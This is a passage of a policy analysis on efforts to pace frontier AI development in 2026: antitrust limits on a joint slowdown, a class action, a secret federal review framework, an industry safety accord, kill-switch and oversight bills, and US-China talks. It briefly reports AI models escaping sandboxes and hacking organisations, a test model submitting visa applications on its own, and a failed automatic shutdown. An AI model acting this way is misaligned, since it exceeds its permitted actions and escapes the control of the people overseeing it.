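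Companies can be deterred from useful cooperation because they are unsure whether the law allows it. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argued that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint safety testing and information sharing even when these are clearly beneficial. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, made the same point and suggested that Congress could copy the exemption it had created for companies that share information about cyber threats.

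That exemption is a good model for letting companies exchange safety findings, but less so for letting them delay training together. Sharing a warning about a cyberattack does not make any company's product worse or delay its release. An exemption for slowing down would have to permit what antitrust law is meant to prevent, so Congress would need to limit how long the companies could slow down and what they could discuss, and decide who would supervise them.

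A government-mandated slowdown raises fewer antitrust problems than a voluntary one, because companies that slow down to obey a federal law have not made a private agreement. This complicates the contrast the press drew in July. One company can slow down without the government's help, but several companies that want to slow down together may need at least its permission, even when the slowdown is voluntary.

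The companies would also have trouble enforcing their agreement. If one of them broke it, the others could resume racing. But if they joined forces to punish that company, for instance by cutting off its access to cloud computing, this group boycott might violate antitrust law too. A government could instead write a penalty for racing into law.

### Washington's suspicion and the experts' answers

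The first sign of how the Trump administration viewed Amodei's request came on 15 September, when FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. Godoy reported that Ferguson thought the regulations would protect established companies from new competitors, and that an exemption would make this worse. Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

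His suspicion applies more to permission for a coordinated slowdown than to permission for a few conversations about safety. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies did approach Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The administration called this "moat-digging," implying that the companies wanted to keep competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also criticized the request, calling it "a ruse," and proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington had better leadership.

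Senators sought to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defense bill, and Gold (2026) reported that the effort had become more significant as the debate over AI safety grew.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The Chamber is a business lobby, but it chose experts from across the political spectrum. Most opposed a formal exemption, though many of those thought guidance from the agencies would help.

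Several experts suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. One wanted officials to answer such requests promptly but warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another thought a letter would suit the problem well but had little confidence in the current agencies. A third opposed any antitrust exemption and wanted regulation instead, saying the developers had shown they would not put safety first on their own.

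The expert who gave the sharpest answer thought that the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably ruled out trading competition against safety, and that the antitrust agencies lacked the authority and expertise to do so anyway. Accepting safety as a justification could also lead to accepting many other social and economic goals. The expert still preferred guidance to an exemption, because agencies can change guidance more easily than Congress can change a law. But if this reading of the case is right, guidance may not help much with a joint slowdown. The agencies could promise not to sue, but they could not change how a court would decide a case that someone else brought.

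The experts had a better case for guidance on ordinary safety cooperation. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, likewise thought companies had more room to work together on safety than the debate over a waiver suggested. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he wrote that several existing routes already offered different degrees of protection and oversight.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

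Chatbot subscribers sued the four companies without waiting for the agencies to act. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC 10News, reported that the suit was filed in a federal court in California on 18 September. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, four subscribers claim on behalf of a larger group that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

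The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked emails or confidential witnesses. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as acceptance. It also cites OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who confirmed on 15 September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The subscribers do not claim the companies' safety concerns are fake, according to The Next Web's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). They may not need to, because even a sincere fear might not be a defence under *Professional Engineers*.

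The subscribers also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows intent. The argument about the waiver is weak. A company might request one because it has not yet made an agreement and wants to know whether it can legally do so. If courts treated such requests as evidence of guilt, companies would have a reason to stop making them. Altman had written about starting to provide confidence in safety, and his main example was something OpenAI could do alone.

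Lehane's statement could be more damaging, depending on what the companies were working on. If they spent several weeks comparing safety tests, their work would resemble the case in which two companies exchange findings, but negotiating a training delay would be much riskier. The public evidence against SpaceXAI looks weaker, since three approving words from Musk are hardly a promise to slow down.

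The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something. OpenAI paused some of its training in August, but that was before the alleged agreement, and it released GPT-6 Astra in early September. It would be hard to show that an agreement at most a few weeks old gave customers a worse product.

The case was two days old and no court had ruled on it when The Next Web described the complaint. Companies in such a case can normally first ask the judge to dismiss it, arguing that the statements don't plausibly suggest an agreement. If the judge refused, the subscribers could demand internal documents about the companies' talks. That prospect might make lawyers at the four companies cautious about further talks, whether or not the subscribers eventually won.

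### The European position

An American waiver would not protect the companies in Europe, where all four do business. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition within the EU, including agreements between foreign companies. The European Commission can fine a company that breaches it up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Before 2004, companies could notify the European Commission of an agreement and ask for an individual exemption. The EU abolished that system, so Amodei could not obtain the same kind of waiver in Brussels. The Next Web reported that nobody had asked for one as of 12 September, and that the Commission's only soft safe harbour for standards agreed by competitors covers sustainability.

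Companies now have to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies for the exception in Article 101. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress, and it must give consumers a fair share of the benefit. It must not restrict competition more than necessary, or allow the companies to eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

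Sharing safety findings could meet these conditions fairly easily, but a six-month training delay would be harder to defend. The companies would have to argue that delaying new technology promotes technical progress, perhaps because a serious accident would set the field back further. They would also need to show that they were still competing in important ways. The Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, but this gives companies less certainty than the exemptions it used to grant.

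### Whether the companies reached an agreement

The companies came closest to announcing an agreement in mid-September. In an interview on 11 September, Altman alluded to a pact he was making with other AI leaders to slow down while safety research caught up (Shontell, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s exclusive interview with Fortune’s Alyson Shontell*). He also said that he would have no problem standing up to investors if he had to pause or stop development, and that OpenAI would not go public until 2027.

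The pact does not seem to have become a published agreement with limits and a way to check them. Amodei and Altman made matching promises to give independent evaluators access, but those promises do not limit training. In November OpenAI was still proposing that laboratories adopt shared safety checks before building more capable AI, which suggests they had not yet agreed on any.

Antitrust law was probably not the only obstacle. Altman had told his staff that some laboratories might refuse to join, and the companies had not settled what to limit or how to verify it. The law also affects how they could settle those questions, because a plaintiff could use a detailed private plan for slowing down together as evidence against them.

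## What governments did after the letter

The employees' letter had asked for support from the US government, an international effort, and technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. A government can permit agreements that antitrust law would otherwise forbid, and it can negotiate with other countries. By early December 2026, the Trump administration had introduced voluntary reviews of new models, obtained safety promises from six companies and begun a dialogue with China about AI risks. It had not publicly agreed to help develop tools for slowing AI development.

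### An unpublished framework for reviewing models

Nolan reported on 30 July that Trump had said the government was "looking at controls" for AI. Officials were already working on one such control, a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which his executive order of 2 June had given them 60 days to design. On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time but declined to describe its contents or give a start date. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

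The next day, officials explained the framework to a small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, and told them it would stay private. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the companies agreed to the arrangement. They may have accepted the terms only in principle, since Forlini (2026) described them as companies that "may choose to participate".

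The June order classified the test of a model's cyber abilities and the threshold for a review, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Outsiders therefore rely on accounts from people who attended the briefing or heard about it. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, though one of Nolan's sources said officials had not clearly defined either condition. For the 30-day review, officials wanted models that were almost ready to launch, not early checkpoints. Open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worried Washington most, appear to be outside the framework.

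A review at that stage comes too late to slow training. It can delay a release by up to a month, but only if the developer agrees. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) pointed out that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

One reported term might slow development a little: during the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, where the developer's own employees would have limited access to it. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days, and each one doubles the speed of its research. If staff have to return to the older model for 30 of those days, research averages 1.75 times the old speed instead of 2, a loss of one eighth. The loss would be smaller if the company already had an early version of its next model. A company that disliked the rule could also decline the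 review.

Critics disagreed about whether the framework was too weak or too strong. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies can read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and feared that it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. His worry is plausible even though the framework is voluntary, because in June the government used export controls on Anthropic after the company reportedly refused a voluntary request.

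Secrecy also made the framework less useful as a voluntary scheme. Companies that had not attended the briefing might stay out because they knew too little about it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by 9 September a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the document. The framework was still private when CBS News covered it in September.

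### The September accord and the December deadlines

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI announced a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give oversight staff enough authority to prevent hacking. They also promised outside evaluations and an independent board committee to review their progress. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding". Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start".

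An internal safety team helps only if managers listen to it. Duball noted a recent *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored its staff's security concerns months before the Hugging Face breach. The board committee and the outside evaluator might make such warnings harder to ignore if someone passes the warnings on to them.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. The administration assigned the question of how to handle AI to a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. One of its vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who had been suspicious of an antitrust exemption for AI companies.

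The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day work period ending on 12 February 2027. The members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", but did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Model control and accountability is the subject closest to pacing.

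Another vice chair, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, was to build a system through which companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification", though Stan mentions no penalty. Such reports could help officials judge when a slowdown was necessary, a question the employees' letter left open. But the companies would write the reports themselves, and officials could not tell from accounts of what went wrong how fast AI is advancing.

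On 3 December the task force and the six companies set deadlines for the September promises. By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its independent board committee. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to an accord that remains nonbinding.

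The auditors are the closest thing to a tool for pacing that the administration obtained. If companies ever agreed to slow down, an auditor already working inside one could quickly start checking that it had. For now, the auditors' job is to check safety, not speed. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they have no deadline for finishing. Each company also hires its own auditor, so it could choose a lenient one.

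Nvidia made the same promises as the others, which seems a missed opportunity. It develops AI models, but it matters to a slowdown mainly because it sells chips. Its sales records would help a government build the register of chips that an international agreement would need, but the December commitments do not cover those records.

### Bills in Congress and new powers in Europe

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, backed the employees' letter on 4 August. He correctly described it as asking for government support for an international effort to develop tools, but he also called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", which the letter had not requested (Office of Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026)). His main reason was that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had "escaped" and hacked real organisations.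 OpenAI's models had done so, but Anthropic's had not broken out of a sandbox. His statement did not propose a bill or offer money for the tools.

Members of Congress had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require AI companies to have a working way to switch off, pause or "throttle" their models. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California who promoted the bill, said in early August that Congress had to pass it that year because advanced closed models were already hacking other companies. The account his office posted on his website, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), leaves out who could order a shutdown, what would justify one, and the penalty for a company that could not carry one out.

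Such a law would address a weakness exposed when OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September. The bill would provide an emergency stop but would not pace development, because a company could install a reliable switch and then train models as fast as before. To "throttle" an existing model is to reduce the speed at which it runs, which would slow the development of the next model only if the existing one is doing the research. The requirement also suits closed models better than open ones, because a developer cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded.

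The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsored, would create a civilian-led framework for overseeing frontier AI. Trahan objected to the White House's approach because she wanted oversight where "it can be seen and questioned", not inside the national security apparatus. Public oversight could make a later slowdown more legitimate, but Nolan described the bill as mainly about who should supervise AI companies, not how fast they should move. An earlier bipartisan draft from June would also have created a federal framework while temporarily overriding some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

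By the end of September, Duball described Congress as at an impasse, with Trump still opposed to federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made the House's earlier AI report obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Neither the Kill Switch Act nor the FRONTIER Act appears to have become law by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

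The European Union gained stronger powers in August. It can now inspect AI models that companies plan to release in the EU, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers, according to the article on Lieu's website. These powers come from a 2024 law, so they were not a response to the letter. They could give American companies a reason to delay an unsafe release, but they set no limit on the pace of training.

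### The US–China dialogue

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start talks between their governments, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. By 21 July, Reuters had reported that officials planned to hold the talks in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The letter came out a week later, so it did not prompt the talks.

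The two presidents met in Washington on 24 and 25 September. In its fact sheet, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It also promised another exchange by November (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*). The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, played down the results, saying there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

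Some people compared the channel to the Cold War telephone hotline between Washington and Moscow. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the governments did not explain which incidents would justify using it or what each would have to disclose. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that in mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

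On 10 November, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent set out the agenda for the next exchange, to be held in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi planned to meet during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders on 18 and 19 November. Bessent expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of AI. He also said their interests would "not always coincide". The plan contained no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), and the governments do not seem to have announced any joint work on pacing or verification since.

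Sharing test methods could still help with a later agreement. If both countries measured dangerous capabilities the same way, they could agree to stop when a model reached a particular score. They would also need to know what was happening in each other's data centres, because a country could train a model past that score and never release it.

In public, Chinese officials supported cooperation more than any particular limit. Xi said at the September summit that AI should remain "under human control", according to Mills. At the dinner where Bessent spoke, Chinese ambassador Xie Feng urged both countries to make cooperation their main approach and manage their differences properly, as 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported. Neither remark commits China to slowing down or accepting inspectors.

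In late July, Chinese state media and commentators also said that the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times. They expected Washington to tighten its restrictions on Chinese AI anyway. If Chinese leaders share this view, they may see an American proposal for pacing as an attempt to protect a shrinking lead.

### How much of the request the government met

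The table compares each result with the three parts of the employees' request.

| | Support from the US government | International effort | Tools for pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model review framework** | For reviews before release | None | None, apart from a possible limit on developers' own use of a model |
| **Accord and task force** | For voluntary safety controls | None | Auditors and incident reports that might help later |
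| **Bills in Congress** | From individual members | None | An emergency stop and civilian oversight, if they pass |
| **US–China dialogue** | For talks about AI risks | Yes, between two countries | An alert channel and shared testing methods, but no verification of limits |

The government did best on the international effort, which it had begun before the employees asked, and worst on the tools for slowing development. None of its measures funds research on verification, defines what a limit would restrict or gives anyone the job of deciding when to slow down. The science advisers' report on "model control and accountability" might cover some of this, but as of 15 October it had only been commissioned.

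Most of the measures deal with safety at release or after an incident, whereas the letter was mainly about automated research inside companies. The December commitments come closer to the letter's concern, because a team that monitors a company's models might also monitor the ones that do its research. Even so, a company could meet every deadline while its research accelerated.

### Why Washington went no further

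Trump's main reason was China. Berkowitz reported that he had said beating it mattered most in the AI race. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) that he also dismissed the idea that AI could take over the world. If he thought that risk was negligible, he had little reason to give up even a small part of the American lead.

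He gave a more practical reason when he announced the accord, saying AI models were so complex that it was very hard for somebody to "get into" them. This is an odd argument for an agreement that depends on external auditors. He relied on companies to police themselves rather than on rules, and expected the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who misused AI.

Prosecution may deter criminals, but it is less suited to misalignment, where a model causes harm that nobody intended. Courts would have to hold the developer responsible, and a class action over the Hugging Face breach is testing whether they will. Even if they do, developers would be liable only for harm, so a company that expected to avoid accidents could keep racing. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that reducing the risks would take strong liability, regulation and a fundamental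 change in "the race dynamics".

The administration also distrusted international governance, which it had said would hobble the United States. A dialogue with one rival avoids that problem because it gives no outside body authority over either country. But the dialogue leaves out Britain, the EU and every other country that might host a large data centre, so it could not by itself enforce a worldwide limit.

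The letter asked for help with tools that could let the United States and China check on each other. It did not ask the United States to slow down alone, and competition with China is a good argument against doing so. The administration could have supported work on the tools without slowing any American company, though it would have had to spend some money, and testing the equipment in real data centres might have exposed secrets.
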